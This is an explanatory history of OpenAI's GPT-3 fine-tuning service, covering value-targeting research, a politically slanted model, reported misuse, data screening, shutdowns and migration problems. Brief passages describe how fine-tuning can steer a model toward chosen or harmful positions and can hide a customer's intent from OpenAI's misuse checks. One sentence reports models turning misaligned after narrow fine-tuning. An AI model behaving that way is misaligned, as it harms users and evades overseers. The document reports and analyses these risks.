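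An automated toxicity scorer, Perspective, gave similar results. Among the largest models, the base model had the highest toxicity and the fine-tuned one the lowest, with the control in between. Good writing alone helped somewhat, but the content of the answers mattered more. The training did little damage to the model's other abilities. On 12 of 18 tests of skills such as arithmetic and word puzzles, the largest fine-tuned model scored within one percentage point of the base model. Its biggest loss was about two points, on adding six-digit numbers.

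Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, so the model had applied the positions to new questions. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that it was drawing on similar views in its original training text. If so, the 80 examples mainly showed the model which of the many views in that text to adopt.

The same explanation means the method could also work for harmful positions. Raters measured agreement with positions the researchers had chosen, and nothing in the procedure requires those positions to be good. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that PALMS could in theory support "nearly any position" because GPT-3 had learned from so much text. They did not test this, but they suggested training a comparison model on the opposite values. They also expected larger models to need fewer examples for the same change.

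### RightWingGPT

In early 2023 David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, used the public API to give davinci a political slant. He had given 15 political orientation tests to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and 14 had classified its answers as left-leaning (Rozado 2023, *Danger in the Machine*). He wanted to show how cheaply someone could build a right-leaning model, and called his RightWingGPT. The training answers favoured low taxes, traditional family values and a strong military, and drew partly on conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton.

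*RightWingGPT*, a Marginal Revolution blog post from February 2023, quoted Rozado as saying the model was a davinci model from the GPT-3 family, but his March report placed it in the newer GPT-3.5 family. The first description is almost certainly right, because the original GPT-3 davinci was the only davinci model that customers could fine-tune. Rozado also used a newer model, text-davinci-003, to produce more training examples by rewording the ones he had.

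His figures for the data also differ. Both versions include 354 answers to political test questions, but his February account, quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, adds 489 longer answers, while the March report adds 224. In the February account, rewording brought the final training set to 5,282 examples, about six for every original answer.

Rozado put the computing cost of all his trials, training and testing at less than $300, which is believable given OpenAI's prices. At davinci's training price, $300 would pay for four epochs on 5,282 examples averaging about 470 tokens each. Most answers to test questions would have been much shorter than that, which would have left money for trial runs. The $300 doesn't include the time he spent collecting and editing the answers.

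Rozado reported that his fine-tuned model consistently gave right-leaning answers on political tests he had not used for training, and people who tried it in a private demonstration agreed that it leaned right. The experiment shows that a customer could cheaply obtain a model with a chosen political slant. But Rozado compared the model with ChatGPT and not with davinci before fine-tuning, so his results can't establish how much the training changed davinci's political leaning.

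It is also unclear whether RightWingGPT would have broken OpenAI's rules if Rozado had released it. The 2021 guidelines prohibited content meant to influence the political process or to be used in campaigns, and the 2023 policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. A chatbot that argues for lower taxes when someone asks about taxes does not obviously break either rule.

### The misuse OpenAI reported

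OpenAI had long worried about political manipulation. It designed its early rules and detection systems around risks it had predicted, such as misleading political content, and focused particularly on influence operations, in which people spread propaganda under false pretences. It also limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier operations had used long misleading articles.

By March 2022, OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. These included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some kinds of misuse, and others were more common than it had expected. In a trial with longer outputs, it also found that the length limits had little effect on rule-breaking. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might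 be the greater danger.

This account is useful mainly as a list of the misuse OpenAI had noticed. OpenAI didn't say how many customers it had checked, how many cases fell into each category or how much misuse it thought it had missed. It also didn't separate fine-tuned models from base models. The hundreds of cases therefore can't show whether people who fine-tuned GPT-3 misused it more often than other customers, or whether fine-tuning made their misuse more effective.

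Fine-tuning could also have made some misuse harder to spot. Someone using base davinci to write spam would probably include a few sample adverts in each prompt, which would reveal the purpose. With a fine-tuned model, the prompt might contain only a product name. OpenAI could still examine the output, but the clearest evidence of the customer's intent would be in the training file.

### Screening the training data

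It is unclear whether OpenAI screened the files that customers uploaded to train GPT-3. OpenAI did not mention screening when it announced the fine-tuning beta or in its February 2023 usage policy. The unsafe text in AI Dungeon's training data got through whatever checks existed in 2020, but Latitude had a special arrangement, so this is weak evidence about the later self-serve API. Rozado's file is also inconclusive, since a screening system might well have accepted his examples.

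In August 2023, OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, through a new endpoint and announced that it would screen training data. To preserve the original model's safety features, OpenAI said it would pass the data through its Moderation API, an automated tool that detects prohibited content, and through a second system that used GPT-4, a more capable model. Such screening is meant to detect unsafe examples, but research on "emergent misalignment" in 2025 found that fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make a model behave badly on subjects that the training examples never mentioned.

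## Why was the service shut down, and what became of the fine-tuned models?

On 6 July 2023, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down the four GPT-3 base models and every model customers had fine-tuned from them. It wanted customers to move from the Completions API to the Chat Completions API, which it had introduced that March and already accounted for 97% of GPT use on the API. Chat requests consist of labelled messages, which keep a developer's instructions separate from what a user types. OpenAI said this often gave better results and made it harder for users to insert their own instructions. It also wanted to use its computing capacity more efficiently.

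OpenAI did not say whether the 97% referred to requests, tokens or revenue, and it gave no figure for fine-tuned models. These shared the other 3% with the untuned base models and instruction-following models such as text-davinci-003, so they can't have made up much of OpenAI's traffic. That makes the argument about capacity plausible, since a rarely used model still takes up hardware while idle. But a customer's entire product could depend on a model that accounted for a tiny share of that traffic.

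### Why OpenAI could redirect some requests but not others

An ordinary request to davinci contained the model's name and some text to continue. OpenAI could pass that text to a different model, which would still continue it but might write differently. The customer didn't have to do anything, and OpenAI promised that on the day of the shutdown it would make this switch for all four base models.

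A customer who had fine-tuned davinci had paid for changes to one particular set of weights:

```
fine-tuned weights = davinci's weights + changes learned from the customer's examples
```

The changes fine-tuning made to davinci worked only with the rest of davinci's weights. In another model, the weight in the same position has a different function, and a model of another size doesn't have the same positions. If OpenAI used LoRA, it could have stored the changes in a small separate file, but they would still have worked only with davinci.

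Customers couldn't run their fine-tuned models elsewhere because they didn't have the weights. To give a customer a working copy, OpenAI would have had to hand over GPT-3 itself. Customers could reuse only their training examples, so OpenAI told them to fine-tune a replacement.

OpenAI was also retiring its older embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. Numbers from different models aren't comparable, so customers who used the older models had to process their documents again, and OpenAI offered to pay for it. OpenAI acknowledged that replacing a fine-tuned model was also challenging. It offered customers with fine-tuned models support and priority access to fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but did not mention paying for retraining.

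The embedding offer can't have been very expensive, because 99.9% of embedding use was already on the newest model. Retraining fees were often small too. The fee for the email sorter on davinci, for example, was $12. For many customers, the time spent preparing data and testing the new model would have been a bigger burden than the fees.

### The replacements and their prices

OpenAI first promised a successor to each base model. In *Using fine-tuned model after deprecation of davinci*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quoted the original wording, which listed ada-002, babbage-002, curie-002 and davinci-002. A reply explained that OpenAI had released only two of them and that there was no new curie. The July announcement now names only those two.

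On 22 August 2023, OpenAI released babbage-002 to replace ada and babbage, and davinci-002 to replace curie and davinci. Customers had to fine-tune the new models through a new endpoint. OpenAI said it would turn off the old endpoint and the old models on 4 January 2024, which left customers about 19 weeks to move. On its *davinci 002* page, OpenAI advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead.

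The table compares fine-tuning prices in US dollars per million tokens.

| Old model | Training | Use | Replacement | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | $0.40 | $1.60 | babbage-002 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| babbage | $0.60 | $2.40 | babbage-002 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| curie | $3.00 | $12.00 | davinci-002 | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| davinci | $30.00 | $120.00 | davinci-002 | $6.00 | $12.00 |

Davinci customers gained most, since the replacement, davinci-002, cost a fifth as much to train and a tenth as much to use. Retraining the email sorter on it would have cost $2.40. Curie customers who switched to davinci-002 paid the same for use but twice as much for training. Using a fine-tuned davinci-002 still cost six times as much as using the untuned model, which cost $2 per million tokens.

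One customer complained on the forum that replacing a fine-tuned babbage model would triple the cost, but withdrew the complaint after realising that fine-tuned babbage-002 was staying. Another participant pointed out that if babbage-002 wasn't good enough to replace babbage, the next step up was davinci-002, which cost five times as much to use as babbage had.

Some developers thought the new models were worse. One wrote in *Trying fine-tuned model on OpenAI platform* that davinci-002 "just stinks" compared with the original davinci, and a commenter in *GPT 3.5-turbo-0125 (Downgrade)* ranked it below even curie. Neither gave test results. The price cut would fit a smaller model, but greater efficiency could also explain it.

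### Moving to the new models

Before the shutdown, OpenAI emailed customers who had used one of the old models in the previous 30 days. It also removed the models early from the Playground, its web page for trying them out, in case some people weren't seeing the emails. In *Old models are already gone*, a user who still needed GPT-3 for documentation tests learned of the shutdown from this early removal. The user had never called the API from code and had little time left to learn how.

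The old training examples didn't always work for customers who retrained on the new models. A developer in *Using the new fine-tunes endpoint for binary classification* had an ada model that sorted texts into two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Each label in the training file began with a space, as OpenAI had recommended for GPT-3. When the developer trained babbage-002 with the same kind of file, the model output a blank space with a probability of almost 100%.

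Another forum member blamed the new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. It had apparently split the label into a space and a digit. The request allowed only one token of output, so the answer ended before the digit. The email sorter would have failed in the same way.

The forum member advised removing the space, and the suggested format also left out the separator between the text and the label. A second developer, who was detecting low-quality writing, retrained on about 3,000 examples in this format, with 0 and 1 as the labels. The new model usually gave a correct label, but after some short texts it produced a comma or a full stop, and the developer considered it less reliable than the old one. The missing separator may have been the cause, since nothing marked the end of the text and punctuation is a natural way to continue a short text.

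Moving to a chat model meant rewriting the training file. The developer who started the thread *Trying fine-tuned model on OpenAI platform* had trained a davinci model to score student essays and write feedback, and got an error when submitting the same data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each example now had to be a conversation, with the grading criteria as standing instructions, the essay as the user's message, and the score and feedback as the assistant's reply. Another participant warned that training would also work differently, because the new examples would have to build on or override the identity and way of chatting that GPT-3.5 Turbo already had.

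### The judge that researchers lost

Some researchers used a fine-tuned GPT-3 model to take measurements, and they lost access to it when the service shut down. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a test of 817 questions to measure whether language models repeat common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

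Scoring the answers by hand was expensive, so Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, about curie's estimated size, to label an answer to one of the questions as true or false. They trained this model, GPT-judge, on 6,900 reference answers they had written and about 15,500 model-generated answers that people had labelled. On answers from models left out of its training, its labels matched the human verdict 90–96% of the time. They trained a similar model to label whether answers were informative, because a model that always replied "No comment" would never say anything false.

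The fine-tuned judge became the standard way to score written answers on the benchmark, according to *TruthFlow* (2025), which had to use GPT-4 instead. *LoFiT* (2024) also switched to GPT-4, giving it the question's reference answers and asking whether the new answer was true. GPT-4 and the original judge make different mistakes, so part of any difference between a score from 2022 and one from 2024 could come from the change of judge. Researchers could not measure how much, because they could no longer run the original judge on new answers.

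In February 2024 the Allen Institute for AI described an open replacement on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It had trained two judges, one for truth and one for informativeness, from Meta's downloadable Llama 2 7B model. The new judges were about the size of the old one, and researchers who keep copies can go on using them. They are only meant for TruthfulQA's own questions and may fail on others. Researchers who used GPT-4 instead could not keep a copy. *LoFiT* used the March 2023 version, which OpenAI shut down on 26 March 2026.

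### The end of babbage-002 and davinci-002

Customers who retrained on the two replacement models could fine-tune them for little more than a year. In August 2024, OpenAI announced that it would stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs for both models on 28 October, and recommended GPT-4o mini, a small chat model, instead. Models that were already fine-tuned continued to run.

A developer who tried to fine-tune davinci-002 after the change reported the failure in *Davinci-002 is not available for fine-tuning or does not exist*. OpenAI's documentation still listed the model as available for fine-tuning. The developer had labelled the new model "truthful", so this may have been an attempt to rebuild the TruthfulQA judge.

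OpenAI later set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the two base models and 23 October 2026 for their fine-tuned versions. By mid-November, its list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included them. OpenAI had recommended GPT-5.4 mini to customers losing a fine-tuned version. But a forum member's list from July 2026, in *Deprecation notice*, shows only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions as still open to training after October, so customers could not fine-tune the recommended model.

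### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

By then OpenAI was closing fine-tuning altogether. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027 and can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI shuts down the base models.

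OpenAI told customers it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, prompting was now cheaper and faster, and the company was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and benefits if companies put their effort into the software around a model.

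The explanation is plausible for many of the tasks that customers gave GPT-3. A current model can sort emails from a sentence of instructions, while base davinci needed examples. But OpenAI published no usage figures this time, and falling demand would be weak evidence anyway, because customers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.5. They had to choose between a tuned older model and an untuned newer one, so their choice doesn't show whether they would have wanted to tune the newer one.

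Some developers still had a use for fine-tuning. One who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to play characters wrote in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough to keep a personality consistent. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, developers objected that they would lose the money they had spent on training, that OpenAI had already left them few models to tune, and that they could not use the remaining products to experiment with machine learning. One suspected that OpenAI was short of processors and might bring fine-tuning back when it had more.

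Companies could still fine-tune elsewhere. Sawers noted that Google offered fine-tuning for Gemini and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude, and that anyone could fine-tune an open model with LoRA. A customer protesting in *Deprecation notice* planned to switch to models from the French company Mistral, Chinese models or open-source ones before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. With an open model, a customer can keep the weights and decide when to stop using them.

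On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, along with all models fine-tuned from them. A model fine-tuned on the last permitted day would work for eight days. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave these customers three. One customer protested on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it has not said whether this will cover fine-tuned versions.
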